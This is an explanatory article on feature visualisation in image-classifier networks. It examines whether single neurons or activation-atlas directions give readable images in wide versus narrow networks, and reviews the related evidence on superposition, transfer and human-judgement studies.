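# Feature visualisation in wide neural networks: single neurons or directions?

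## Neurons, directions and images made to excite them

Feature visualisation is a way of finding out what a trained neural network responds to. A researcher picks a component inside the network and uses a computer to synthesise, pixel by pixel, an image that makes the component respond as strongly as possible. If the image is covered in dog snouts, the component probably has something to do with dog snouts. Most of this work concerns networks that classify photographs, because their inputs are pictures and a person can look at the resulting images.

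The component is usually a single neuron, but it can equally be a combination of neurons. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks work inside, have disagreed for more than a decade about which is the better unit of study.

### A layer as a space

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. Each neuron computes one number by taking a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and applying a simple non-linear function. This is most often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs its task well. Afterwards the weights stay fixed and only the input varies. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. A layer's width, written n, is the number of neurons in it. Its activation vector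 is the list of n numbers it produces for one input.

In a hidden layer with only two neurons, A and B, a photograph might produce an activation of 3 in A and 1 in B, giving the activation vector (3, 1). If A is the horizontal axis of a graph and B is the vertical axis, this vector is a point in a plane, and every other photograph also has a point in that plane. Neuron A's activation is the point's horizontal coordinate, which is the same as multiplying the two activations by the weights (1, 0) and adding the results: 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. For neuron B, the weights are (0, 1).

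Other weights work equally well. With (1, 1) the photograph scores 4, and with (1, −1) it scores 2. A second photograph, with activation vector (1, 3), also scores 4 with (1, 1) but scores −2 with (1, −1), so only the second pair of weights distinguishes the two photographs. Each choice of weights corresponds to a line through the plane at some angle, and the axes of A and B are two of infinitely many such lines.

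A layer of n neurons has an activation space of n dimensions, and a direction in it is a list of n weights, v. The response of an activation vector h along that direction is the weighted sum v · h = v₁h₁ + … + vₙhₙ. A single neuron is a direction with one weight equal to 1 and all the others 0, and the n directions of this kind form the neuron basis. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a direction in the same way.

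Each neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of the current layer's activations, so it can pick up a signal along a direction that combines several neurons as easily as a signal in a single neuron. However, the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately and on no other direction. This gives some reason to expect meaningful signals to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

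Most image classifiers use convolutional layers, which apply the same weights to every patch of an image and so produce a grid of activation vectors, one per patch. According to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), each neuron is evaluated hundreds of times per image. A set of shared weights, together with its outputs at all positions, forms a channel, which counts as one neuron.

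### Climbing the gradient

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method under the name activation maximisation. They wrote it as a search for the input

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x),$$

where θ stands for the trained weights, x for the input image and h for the activation of neuron i in layer j. The condition on the length of x holds the overall strength of the input at a fixed value ρ. Without it, the search could often raise the activation just by turning up the contrast.

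Training a network means computing how its error changes with each weight and adjusting the weights accordingly. Feature visualisation runs the same calculus on a different variable. The weights stay still, and the pixels move. In its usual modern form, the procedure goes like this:

1. Choose a target, meaning one number that depends on the image. It can be the activation of a neuron or the response along a direction.
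2. Fill an image with random noise.
3. Shift, rescale and rotate the image by small random amounts.
4. Run it through the network, read off the target and compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel the rate at which the target would rise if that pixel grew brighter.
5. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the target, then return to step 3.

Erhan and colleagues did not use step 3. They worked with handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and natural image patches of 12 × 12, and after every update they rescaled the image to the average strength of the real data. They tried nine random starts for each neuron. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because the mathematics does not guarantee a single peak. Some neurons in the third layer produced shapes resembling digits. But on patches of 20 × 20 pixels the search no longer settled on one pattern,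 and they suspected that the method had worked only because their images were so simple.

Replacing a neuron with a direction changes only step 1. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which studies directions that stand for concepts such as "pool table" or "horse", maximises the response along the direction divided by the length of the activation vector, so that an image cannot score well merely by exciting every neuron at once. Keeping the other steps the same allows controlled comparisons between neurons and directions. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which applies feature visualisation to image-generating models, synthesises one image for a raw channel and another for a direction that an auxiliary network has found in the same layer. It attributes any difference in readability to the choice of target.

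### Why the search drifts into noise

Without step 3 or a similar restraint, the result is usually an image full of high-frequency patterns, in which brightness flips from one pixel to the next, but the neuron still responds to it strongly. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) calls this a "neural network optical illusion" and reports that carefully tuning the step size did not prevent it.

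Part of the explanation is the number of possible images. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 adjustable numbers, and photographs make up a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Training shapes a neuron's response to photographs and leaves its response to everything else more or less to chance. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) point out in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* that so many images satisfy the objective that a search guided only by the gradient will find an unrecognisable one. Adversarial examples, images with tiny pixel changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer, seem to come from the same weakness. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) note in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the noisy patterns appear less often in networks trained to resist such attacks.

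The gradient also has its own bias. Many image networks shrink their layers by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small block. On the way back, the gradient reaches just one position per block, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) found that high-frequency content in a standard classifier's gradient jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained copy of the network showed a similar pattern, so the bias comes from the architecture and has little to do with what the network learned. Replacing max-pooling with averaging removed much of the effect. The paper studied maps of the pixels that matter to a decision rather than feature visualisation, but those maps rely on the same gradient.

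The small random movements in step 3 work because this noise depends on exact alignment. A checkerboard that excites a neuron may stop doing so when it shifts by a pixel, but a shifted eye is still an eye. The search now maximises the average of the target over all the random transformations τ, E[f(τ(x))], instead of f(x), and a pattern that works only at one precise position adds little to that average. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves a related result for pixel maps, that taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies and perturbing the input damps them.

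For most of the images in *Feature Visualization*, the procedure moved the picture slightly at each of 2,560 steps, jittering it by up to 16 pixels, scaling it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotating it by at most 5 degrees and jittering it again by up to 8 pixels. It also represented the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, scaled so that the high frequencies had no initial advantage. Other researchers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image during optimisation, but this suppresses real edges along with the noise.

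A stronger restraint is to search only among the outputs of a second network that has learned to generate realistic pictures. The results look the most like photographs, but they are also the least trustworthy, because nobody can tell which parts of the picture reflect the neuron and which come from the generator. Every restraint has this problem to a lesser degree, so a natural-looking image is evidence about a neuron only to the extent that its natural look did not come from the restraint.

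The established restraints do not always work. Fel and colleagues found that high frequencies persisted on large modern classifiers however many transformations they applied. They then fixed the strength of each frequency at its average in real photographs and let the search adjust only the positions of the waves. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) still found repetitive patterns and irrelevant details in the output of that method, and proposed matching the activation statistics of real images instead of maximising anything. The search itself can therefore make a picture unreadable, for directions as well as neurons. *Probing the Probes* reports the same high-frequency artefacts when an unrestrained search is used to make an image for a concept direction.

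### Natural exemplars

A much simpler way to learn what a neuron responds to is to show the network a large set of real images and keep those that excite the neuron most, called its natural exemplars. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) chose exemplars by ranking images from the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by the average activation of a channel. Such images can never be adversarial noise. They also show both moderate and extreme responses, whereas optimising an image from noise normally produces one extreme example.

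Features often appear together in photographs, which makes it hard to tell which one excites a neuron. In the example from *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), dog eyes nearly always appear in dog faces, so dog photographs that excite a neuron do not reveal whether it responds to the eye or the face. A synthetic image should separate them, because the search that produces it adds only what raises the neuron's activation.

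Researchers can check what synthetic images suggest about a neuron against real photographs, and vice versa. For one neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 that much of this literature uses, the synthetic image looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then ran the search again with an added term that made several images differ from one another. Some of the results had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded mostly to fur. The real photographs that excited the neuron supported this reading, and one showed a spoon of about the right colour and texture.

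### Neurons with several meanings

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated patterns. The standard example is unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. According to Olah and colleagues, the synthesised images show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate things, rather than some subtle property that cats and cars share. Other neurons recognise one concept in several forms, like the "grocery store" neuron of Nguyen and colleagues, which responds both to rows of produce and to a shop front. Distinguishing the two kinds is partly a matter of judgement. Polysemantic neurons make a network harder to analyse, since a connection between two neurons that each respond to five patterns could represent any of 25 relations.

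Superposition is one proposed reason why a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a wheel. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are not at right angles to each other. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. They found no such neuron in the next layer, where the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear together, and the network needs one fewer neuron.

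In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers as about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, along each of its neighbours. A ReLU can filter out interference of that size if two features rarely occur at once. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n.

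Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. A layer with two neurons and only two features could place both features at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Each neuron would then respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, reported that the images which excite single neurons look less natural as a layer gains neurons, while some directions in the same layer still respond to natural-looking images. The less natural images could come from a change in what the neurons respond to, perhaps through superposition if that varies with width, or from the search that produces them, which tends to drift into noise. It is also unclear whether readable directions remain in a wide layer as features that the network uses, or look readable because of how researchers pick them.

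## The 2019 experiment on narrow and wide networks

Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained pairs of image classifiers that were about equally accurate but very different in width. For each network, they synthesised images for single neurons in the last hidden layer and for combinations of those neurons. In the wide networks, only the images for combinations were recognisable, and these images showed finer distinctions than those from the narrow networks.

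A layer has infinitely many directions, so a study of combinations of neurons needs a rule for choosing among them. Gilboa and Gur-Ari used the activation atlas, which picks directions that real images produce.

### How an activation atlas works

Shan Carter and colleagues introduced the method in March 2019, in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They ran a million random photographs from the ImageNet training set through InceptionV1 and kept one activation vector per photograph, from a random position away from the edges. For a layer of 512 neurons, this gives a million vectors of 512 numbers each. They found that 100,000 vectors were often enough.

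An algorithm called UMAP then turns each list into a point on a flat map. It finds the nearest neighbours of every activation vector and arranges the points so that neighbours stay close together. *Simple Activation Atlas*, a notebook that reproduces the method with an open-source library called Lucid, uses 20 neighbours per point. It measures closeness by the angle between two vectors, regardless of their lengths.

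Laying a grid over the map groups similar vectors. The average of the vectors in one cell is also a list of n numbers, so it can serve as the weights of a direction v. The notebook skips cells with ten vectors or fewer. Carter and colleagues also tried clustering algorithms such as k-means in place of the map and grid, but judged the resulting images worse and less interpretable. Atlas images are therefore readable partly because the researchers chose the grouping method that made them so.

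The last step is ordinary feature visualisation, with the cell's average as the target. If h is the activation vector that the synthetic image produces, the search maximises

$$(h\cdot v)\left(\frac{h\cdot v}{\|h\|\,\|v\|}\right)^{p}.$$

The first factor is the response along v, and the second is the cosine of the angle between h and v, which is 1 when they point the same way. A larger power p gives the angle more weight relative to the response. The notebook sets p to 4 and raises any cosine below 0.1 to 0.1, so the factor cannot reach zero when the search starts from noise. Gilboa and Gur-Ari write their search as a minimisation, but the Lucid code they worked from maximises the score.

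Before the search starts, the method also whitens the activations, which means rescaling them so that no direction dominates just because activations vary more along it. Suppose neuron A typically has an activation of 10, neuron B typically has an activation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. A cell with the average (10, 1) is then equally typical in both neurons, but a plain weighted sum would give A ten times the weight of B and the search would nearly ignore B. Whitening replaces v with Sv, where

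$$S = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i h_i^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

and the sum runs over the activation vectors of N real images. In the example, S multiplies the first weight by 1/100 and leaves the second alone, so the weights become (0.1, 1). A typical activation in either neuron now adds 1 to the score. Carter and colleagues found that whitening improved the images and wrote that they did not fully understand why.

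They also showed that an atlas can help find image patches that make a network misclassify photographs. When they compared the parts of an atlas that favoured "grey whale" with those that favoured "great white shark", one of the shark images looked like the red stitching on a baseball. They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the classifier's answer changed to great white shark. They tried ten patches found in this way on 1,000 photographs each, and the patches produced the intended wrong answer about two times in five. They cautioned that not every comparison between classes reveals such a patch and that they had tested only one model.

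To visualise a single neuron, Gilboa and Gur-Ari kept this procedure but replaced the cell average with a one-hot vector, a list of weights that picks out one neuron. Both kinds of image therefore come from the same search with the same restraints, although whitening means that the search for a neuron does not maximise exactly that neuron's activation. Rohin Shah argued in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, that the key insight of the atlas was to explain only activations that come from realistic inputs. Unlike a cell average, a one-hot vector generally doesn't meet that condition.

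### The networks

The atlas networks had two blocks of two convolutional layers, with max-pooling at the end of each block. Two fully connected layers followed, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. The final layer gives the class scores, so the atlas covers the hidden layer just before it. A fully connected layer has no separate spatial positions, so each image gives a single activation vector. Gilboa and Gur-Ari used every training image and a grid of 15 × 15 cells. With 50,000 images, each cell would average about 220.

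The experiment used three datasets. On MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, a narrow network with n = 20 and a wide one with n = 2,048 both reached 99.0% accuracy. On translated MNIST, a version with shifted digits, the narrow network reached 96.0% and the wide one 96.8%. On CIFAR-10, which consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, including cars and horses, a narrow network with n = 64 reached 83% and a wide one with n = 2,048 reached 82%.

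A more accurate classifier might well have more natural-looking features whatever its width. Because these networks are nearly equal in accuracy, a difference between their images has to come from something else that differs between them.

The CIFAR-10 networks differed in learning rate as well as width. Gilboa and Gur-Ari set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, to 1/n, where n is the width. This gave about 0.0005 for the wide network and 0.016 for the narrow one, a factor of 32. Any difference between the two networks could therefore come from the learning rate rather than from width. The MNIST networks all used 0.01, so that comparison isolates the effect of width better, and its result was in the same direction.

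### What the images showed

The wide networks' atlases contained distinctions that the narrow networks' atlases lacked. On MNIST, the wide network's atlas separated 4s with a closed top from 4s with an open top, although both have the same label. On translated MNIST, the wide network's atlas contained rings of images ordered by how far the digit had moved. A ring is the natural shape for a shift that wraps round from one edge of the picture to the other, because the largest shift is next to the smallest.

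On CIFAR-10, the wide atlas arranged cars by colour and horses by orientation. The training procedure flipped photographs from left to right at random, so the network received horses facing both ways with the same label. Nothing in the task rewarded it for distinguishing them, but the last hidden layer still contained information about which way a horse faced.

The number of dimensions partly explains this. Ten classes require ten scores, and each score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so the classifier uses at most ten directions in that layer. That leaves at least ten unused directions in a layer of 20 neurons and more than 2,000 in a layer of 2,048, so the wide layer can carry a lot of information about the input that the classifier never uses. This makes it less surprising that a wide atlas shows more detail, but it doesn't explain why single neurons should become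 harder to read.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari considered whether the single-neuron result could be an artefact of a wide layer relying on only a few neurons, perhaps 20, while the rest contributed little. Most neurons picked at random would then give meaningless images, even if the important ones were readable. In that case the activations should be sparse, with few neurons responding to any given image. But they were not sparse, and no small subset of neurons with natural-looking images appeared.

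*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), a later study of wide networks, supports this. It measured how well random groups of neurons from the last hidden layer could classify the training images on their own. Accuracy stayed at almost 100% as long as the group had more than about 50 neurons for a version of MNIST, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. If almost any 100 neurons are enough, the information cannot be confined to one special group. By that estimate, a CIFAR-10 layer with 2,048 neurons would hold about 20 copies of the same code in separate groups of neurons. The narrow networks of 2019, with 20 and 64 neurons, were smaller than a single copy, although the thresholds come from different architectures and may not carry over exactly.

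Gilboa and Gur-Ari looked at a small random sample of neurons, so their result does not rule out a few readable neurons among many unreadable ones. If 20 neurons out of 2,048 gave natural images, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them more than a third of the time.

### The untrained network and the raw pixels

An atlas could look meaningful even if the network had learned nothing, because similar photographs have similar pixels and averaging many of them might give a recognisable picture. Gilboa and Gur-Ari ran two controls for this.

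The first control was an atlas of an untrained convolutional network with 512 neurons in the last hidden layer. UMAP found no clusters, and interpretable images appeared only after training. Images of similar colour did end up near each other, and colour correlates somewhat with class, so even random weights preserve some structure. The control used one intermediate width. It would have been more informative at the widths in the main comparison, because a random layer with 2,048 neurons preserves more of its input than one with 64.

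The other control built an atlas directly from the pixels of MNIST digits, without a network, so each cell held a whitened average of images. The digits still formed clusters, since MNIST is nearly linearly separable (weighted sums of the pixels are almost enough to tell the digits apart). However, the clusters were less distinct than in a trained network, the images were harder to interpret, and there were no sub-clusters for details such as open and closed 4s. The details in the wide atlas therefore come partly from the network.

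### How much the pictures can support

Gilboa and Gur-Ari judged by eye whether an image looked natural, with no numerical score and knowing which network each image came from. This may not matter much for the most extreme cases, but it makes the size of the effect hard to state and even harder to compare with other studies.

Atlases are also hard to compare. Carter and colleagues warned that little can be learned from comparing atlases of even slightly different models side by side, and that the result can be very sensitive to the UMAP settings and grid size. A coarse grid can average away a distinction that a finer one would show. Gilboa and Gur-Ari used the same grid and UMAP settings throughout, which is fair in one sense, but 20 neighbours and a 15 × 15 grid may not suit a space of 20 dimensions as well as one of 2,048. A distinction missing from the narrow atlas could still be present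 in the narrow layer.

The shapes on the map also warrant caution. Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024) quotes the computational biologist Lior Pachter, who reports from work with Tara Chari that UMAP distorts distances, local structure and global structure, and that no theory guarantees its performance. The 2019 claim that shifted digits form a ring depends much more on UMAP's layout than does the finding that open and closed 4s fall in different cells, which is visible in the synthesised images themselves.

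Recent work tests whether a model uses such a shape by changing the model's activations. In *the world inside neural networks*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes a model whose activation vectors for images of a car on a hill lie along a curve, in order of the car's position. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to these vectors and moved the model's activations along it. The car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill, which is evidence that the model uses the curve to represent position. Gilboa and Gur-Ari did not intervene on the activations in this way, so their rings show only that information about position is present in the layer.

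The study also examined only one layer, and that layer is unusually favourable to the atlas. In InceptionV1, Carter and colleagues found textures and simple patterns in the early layers, parts such as eyes and leaves in the middle, and concepts closer to the output classes at the end, so averages over similar images are most likely to look like whole objects in the last layers. Each comparison had only two widths, 20 and 2,048 or 64 and 2,048, so it can't show whether neurons become unreadable gradually or at some threshold. MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have ten classes and tiny images, and a network that must tell a thousand classes apart might use its extra neurons differently.

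### Transfer to a new task

Measuring how much information a layer's activations contain about the input avoids some of these problems, because it doesn't require looking at pictures. Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained networks on one task, then retrained only the last layer on another. The hidden layers did not change, so the new last layer could succeed only if the information it needed was already available as weighted sums of the activations.

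In the first experiment, networks learned to report how far an MNIST digit had moved, and the new last layer had to name the digit. The networks were fully connected, with between 1 and 20 hidden layers, and had about the same number of parameters. A network with L hidden layers of width n, n₀ inputs and n_out outputs has approximately

$$(L-1)\,n^2 + (n_0 + n_{\text{out}} + L)\,n$$

parameters. Gilboa and Gur-Ari chose n for each depth so that this total matched a network with a single hidden layer of 2,000 neurons, which comes to about 1.6 million. For 28 × 28 images, the formula gives about 930 neurons per layer for two hidden layers and about 270 for 20.

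Accuracy on the original task did not depend on width, but accuracy on the new task rose significantly as the networks became wider. The networks had equal parameter counts, so the wide ones did not do better simply because they had more weights. However, keeping the counts equal meant that the widest network was always the shallowest. A digit passes through 20 layers in one network and only one in another, and each layer can discard details that the original task does not need. This experiment alone cannot show whether width or depth made the difference.

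Gur-Ari returned to this question with Golubeva and Neyshabur in *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* They fixed a random set of weights at zero, so that a layer could gain neurons without gaining parameters and without the network losing depth. They found that width was the determining factor for good performance. This supports the idea that width matters separately from the number of parameters, but the result concerns accuracy on the task a network was trained for and gives little evidence about whether its features transfer.

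*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) widened networks while keeping the parameter count fixed, and studied how much different features interfere with one another. In small logical tasks where the researchers knew the features, widening reliably reduced interference. They linked greater width to less polysemanticity and extended the analysis to CIFAR and ImageNet classifiers. If less polysemanticity means more readable neurons, this is the opposite of what Gilboa and Gur-Ari saw. Both results can be true, because the 2019 networks gained parameters as they widened, and the later study measured interference rather than how synthesised images looked.

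The other transfer experiment used CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs labelled with both broad and narrow classes. Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained networks to tell aquatic mammals, fish and flowers apart. They then retrained the last layer on the narrow classes, such as shark and trout or rose and tulip. Each of the three broad classes contains five narrow ones, so guessing would be right about 7% of the time. A linear classifier trained directly on the pixels, with no hidden layer, reached 37.5%. Again the wider networks transferred better, even though they were no better at the broad classes.

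This result agrees with the atlases and doesn't depend on anyone's visual judgement. But better features are not the only possible explanation. A linear classifier on 2,048 neurons has 32 times as many weights as one on 64, so it can fit more complicated distinctions even if the neurons compute random functions of the image. The pixel baseline doesn't separate these explanations, but a comparison with an untrained layer of the same width would, since any advantage over that layer must come from training.

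### Whether narrow networks lack what wide ones learn

In *How does overparameterization affect features?*, Duzgun, Jelassi and Li (2024) dealt with the difference in size by training many narrow networks separately, from different random starting weights, and joining their last-layer activations. They combined enough networks to have at least as many parameters as one wide network. They did this with two kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and with a small language model on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs.

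They then tried to reproduce each neuron of the wide network as a weighted sum of the neurons in the joined collection. Even two wide networks with different starting weights do not match perfectly, so they used that mismatch as the baseline. Joined networks of half the original width did about as well as a second wide network, but at an eighth or a sixteenth of the width the error was much larger. Before training, the joined narrow networks could reproduce the wide one well, so the features they lacked afterwards had come from training and not simply from the wide layer having more random functions.

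A linear classifier trained on the joined networks' activations also scored lower on the original task than one trained on the wide network's, and the gap grew as the individual networks became narrower. When Duzgun and colleagues added the part of the wide network's activations that the narrow ones could not reproduce, accuracy rose. The wide network also failed to reproduce some of what very narrow networks had learned, but adding the missing part did not improve its accuracy.

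This is better evidence than the transfer experiments that wide networks learn useful features narrow ones do not, and it supports the title of the 2019 paper. But it concerns weighted sums of neurons, so it doesn't show whether any single neuron is readable.

Duzgun and colleagues also built a small artificial task to show how width could make the difference. Each input contains five signals, s₁ to s₅, each either +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the sign of s₁ + s₂ + s₃s₄s₅. Using only s₁ and s₂ gives 75% accuracy, because they determine the answer when they agree, which happens half the time, and leave a 50% chance of being right when they differ. The last three signals are useful only together, so a network that has learned s₃ and s₄ but not s₅ gains nothing from those two.

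In a narrow network, only a few neurons respond to each signal at the start of training. Training constantly shrinks the weights, and a neuron keeps responding only if learning its signal brings a benefit. Neurons for s₃, s₄ and s₅ bring no benefit until all three are in place, so in narrow networks they shrink until they stop responding, and they rarely recover. A wide network starts with many such neurons for every signal, and enough of them keep responding. Three hundred joined networks with 100 first-layer neurons each reached 74% on test inputs, while a single network with 30,000 first-layer neurons reached 100%.

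Individual neurons in the wide network's first layer ended up almost perfectly aligned with individual signals, so the network remained readable. Duzgun and colleagues made this outcome more likely by choosing starting weights so that a neuron would rarely respond to more than one signal. Even so, the very wide layer learned more than narrow ones did and kept its features in single neurons.

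## Whether the synthesised images are a fair test of a neuron

Gilboa and Gur-Ari concluded from unnatural-looking images that individual neurons in wide networks do not learn interpretable features, but they did not show natural exemplars for the same neurons. Their conclusion follows only if the search for an activating image works about equally well for every target. If it works worse for neurons in wide layers, a neuron that responds to something as simple as the loop of a 9 could still have an unreadable image.

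### How far the target lies from real images

An atlas direction starts with an advantage because it averages the activations of similar real images, some of which probably produce activations near it. A one-hot target describes a layer in which one neuron is active and all the others are inactive. The activation vectors in the wide networks were not sparse, so a real image is unlikely to produce activations close to that target.

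The angle between an image's activation vector and the chosen neuron's axis grows with the width of the layer. Suppose an image excites all n neurons equally, each with activation a. Its activation vector has length a√n, so the cosine of its angle to any one neuron's axis is a/(a√n) = 1/√n. For n = 20 the cosine is 0.22, an angle of 77 degrees. For n = 2,048 it is 0.02, an angle of almost 89 degrees. Even an image that makes the chosen neuron five times as active as every other neuron has a cosine of 0.75 in the narrow layer and only 0.11 in the wide one. This follows from the geometry and would hold even if every neuron in the wide layer responded to something recognisable.

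The distance matters only if the search takes the angle into account. A search that maximises only the neuron's activation can ignore the other neurons, so any photograph that strongly excites that neuron is a good solution.

### What the objective rewards at each width

The 2019 search did take the angle into account, at least on paper. Gilboa and Gur-Ari print the atlas objective with the same fourth power and lower limit of 0.1 as the notebook *Simple Activation Atlas*, though with an angle sign where the cosine belongs. For a single neuron with activation a, in a layer with activation vector h, their score becomes

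$$a \cdot \max\!\left(0.1,\ \frac{a}{\|h\|}\right)^{4}.$$

The following calculation is not in their paper, but it uses only this formula. Suppose the search starts from an image that excites all neurons equally. At n = 20 the cosine is 0.22, which is above the limit, so the angle affects the score. Raising the chosen neuron's activation by 1% raises the score by about 4.8%, and lowering all the other neurons' activations by 1% raises it by about 3.8%. The search can therefore raise the score almost as much by suppressing the rest of the layer as by exciting the neuron.

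At n = 2,048 the cosine of 0.02 is below the limit, so the formula replaces it with 0.1. The second factor is then constant at 0.0001. Gilboa and Gur-Ari used the Adam optimiser, which rescales its steps to the size of the gradient, so a constant factor makes almost no difference and the search maximises the neuron's activation. The angle affects the search only when the neuron is about 4.5 times as active as every other neuron in the layer.

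The switch happens at a width of 100, where 1/√n equals 0.1. The narrow MNIST networks were well below that width, and the wide networks were far above it. The narrow CIFAR-10 network, with 64 neurons and a cosine of 0.125, was only just below it. The formula therefore sets different requirements at the two widths, which could explain some of the difference between the images.

It is hard to know which width this difference favours. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* reports that emphasising the angle helped, which suggests that the wide networks' neurons lost something useful. But photographs come nowhere near silencing every other neuron in the layer, and the narrow networks' images, which were the readable ones, were pushed to do so.

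The notebook's code computes the cosine by averaging the n products instead of summing them, and it divides by the length of the activation vector but not that of the target. For a plain one-hot target, the result cannot exceed 1/n, which is 0.05 for 20 neurons and 0.0005 for 2,048. Both values are below the limit, so both searches would maximise plain activation and the difference between the widths would disappear. Gilboa and Gur-Ari kept the Lucid code's optimisation settings, so their searches may well have run this way.

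That would leave a different imbalance, between neurons and atlas cells. In the notebook, the averaged product of a real activation vector and its whitened version is 1 on average, at any width. Dividing by the vector's length gives a number above 0.1 whenever that length is below about 10. The angle could therefore matter for atlas cells but not for neurons. It is also unclear whether the one-hot targets were whitened. The notebook whitens every target inside the objective, whereas the paper describes one-hot vectors replacing averages that were already whitened. If the one-hot targets were whitened, each "single neuron" image was for a mixture of neurons.

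Gilboa and Gur-Ari partly answer these objections with their untrained network. Its atlas also used averages of activations from real images as targets, but the pictures were unreadable, so a target taken from real data does not by itself produce a natural image. Training must therefore have contributed something to the readable atlas images. This control does little to defend the single-neuron images, because the objection to those is that a one-hot target is a handicap, and a control with no one-hot targets can't test that.

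A better defence is that the same search produced digit-like images for single neurons in the narrow networks, so it can succeed on a neuron's axis. But at those widths the axis is much closer to real activations. Two easy experiments would separate the explanations. The first would repeat the single-neuron searches at both widths without the angle factor. The second would build a target for each wide-layer neuron by averaging the activation vectors of its natural exemplars, so that neurons get the same kind of target as atlas cells.

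### How much people learn from the images

Even when the search is well behaved, people may not be able to learn anything from the result. Borowski and colleagues replaced judgements about how an image looks with a two-alternative forced-choice task, which has a right answer. In each trial, a participant sees reference images for one channel of InceptionV1, some that excite it strongly and some that excite it as little as possible. Between them are two ordinary photographs, one from each extreme of the channel's activations. The participant picks the photograph they think excites the channel and says how confident they are. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

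In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised reference images and 92% of the time with natural exemplars. Without reference images they were close to chance. They were also more confident with natural exemplars, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

In a second experiment with 23 participants, scores were again higher for natural exemplars than for synthesised images, and the gap was wider (91% to 72%). When participants saw just one strongly exciting image, which is how many papers present a neuron, the scores fell to 73% for natural exemplars and 64% for synthesised images. Experts did no better than newcomers. Channels that earlier researchers had picked for their readable images gave slightly better results than random ones, but the difference was not significant.

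One could object that the test favours natural exemplars, since the two photographs to choose between are also natural images with extreme activations. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations of a network are mainly meant to explain its behaviour on natural inputs. That is a fair answer for the 2019 question, which is about what neurons detect in digits and photographs, but it would be weaker for someone looking for inputs that make a network fail, because those may not resemble anything in the dataset.

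Participants' opinions of the synthesised images varied widely. They found some intuitive and could not match others to any concept they could name. They still answered correctly far more often than chance, sometimes on channels where Borowski and colleagues could not see how they had done it. So an unnatural-looking image can be informative about a neuron, and how natural it looks is a poor measure of how informative it is. However, the 82% accuracy is close to a best case, because the photographs came from opposite ends of each channel's activation range and the experiment was designed to get the highest scores people could reach.

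Supporters of synthesised images claimed that the images separate what causes a neuron to respond from what merely appears alongside the cause. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* tested this with photographs that strongly excited a channel. The researchers made two copies of each photograph and blanked out a square of 90 × 90 pixels in each copy, placed where it reduced the activation most in one and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the channel more, which they should be able to do if they know what causes the response.

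The study recruited 323 people online and gave different groups different reference images. Participants answered correctly about 68% of the time with synthesised images and 60% with no reference images. Natural exemplars, a mixture of synthesised and natural images, and exemplars blurred outside the most important patch each gave 66% or 67%. Synthesised images had a real but small advantage over no reference images, and no significant advantage over natural exemplars. Participants without reference images probably reached 60% by sensible guessing, for instance that covering the main object matters more than covering the background. The online experiment also reproduced the earlier result that natural exemplars help more in the plain forced choice.

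### Images that take a different path through the network

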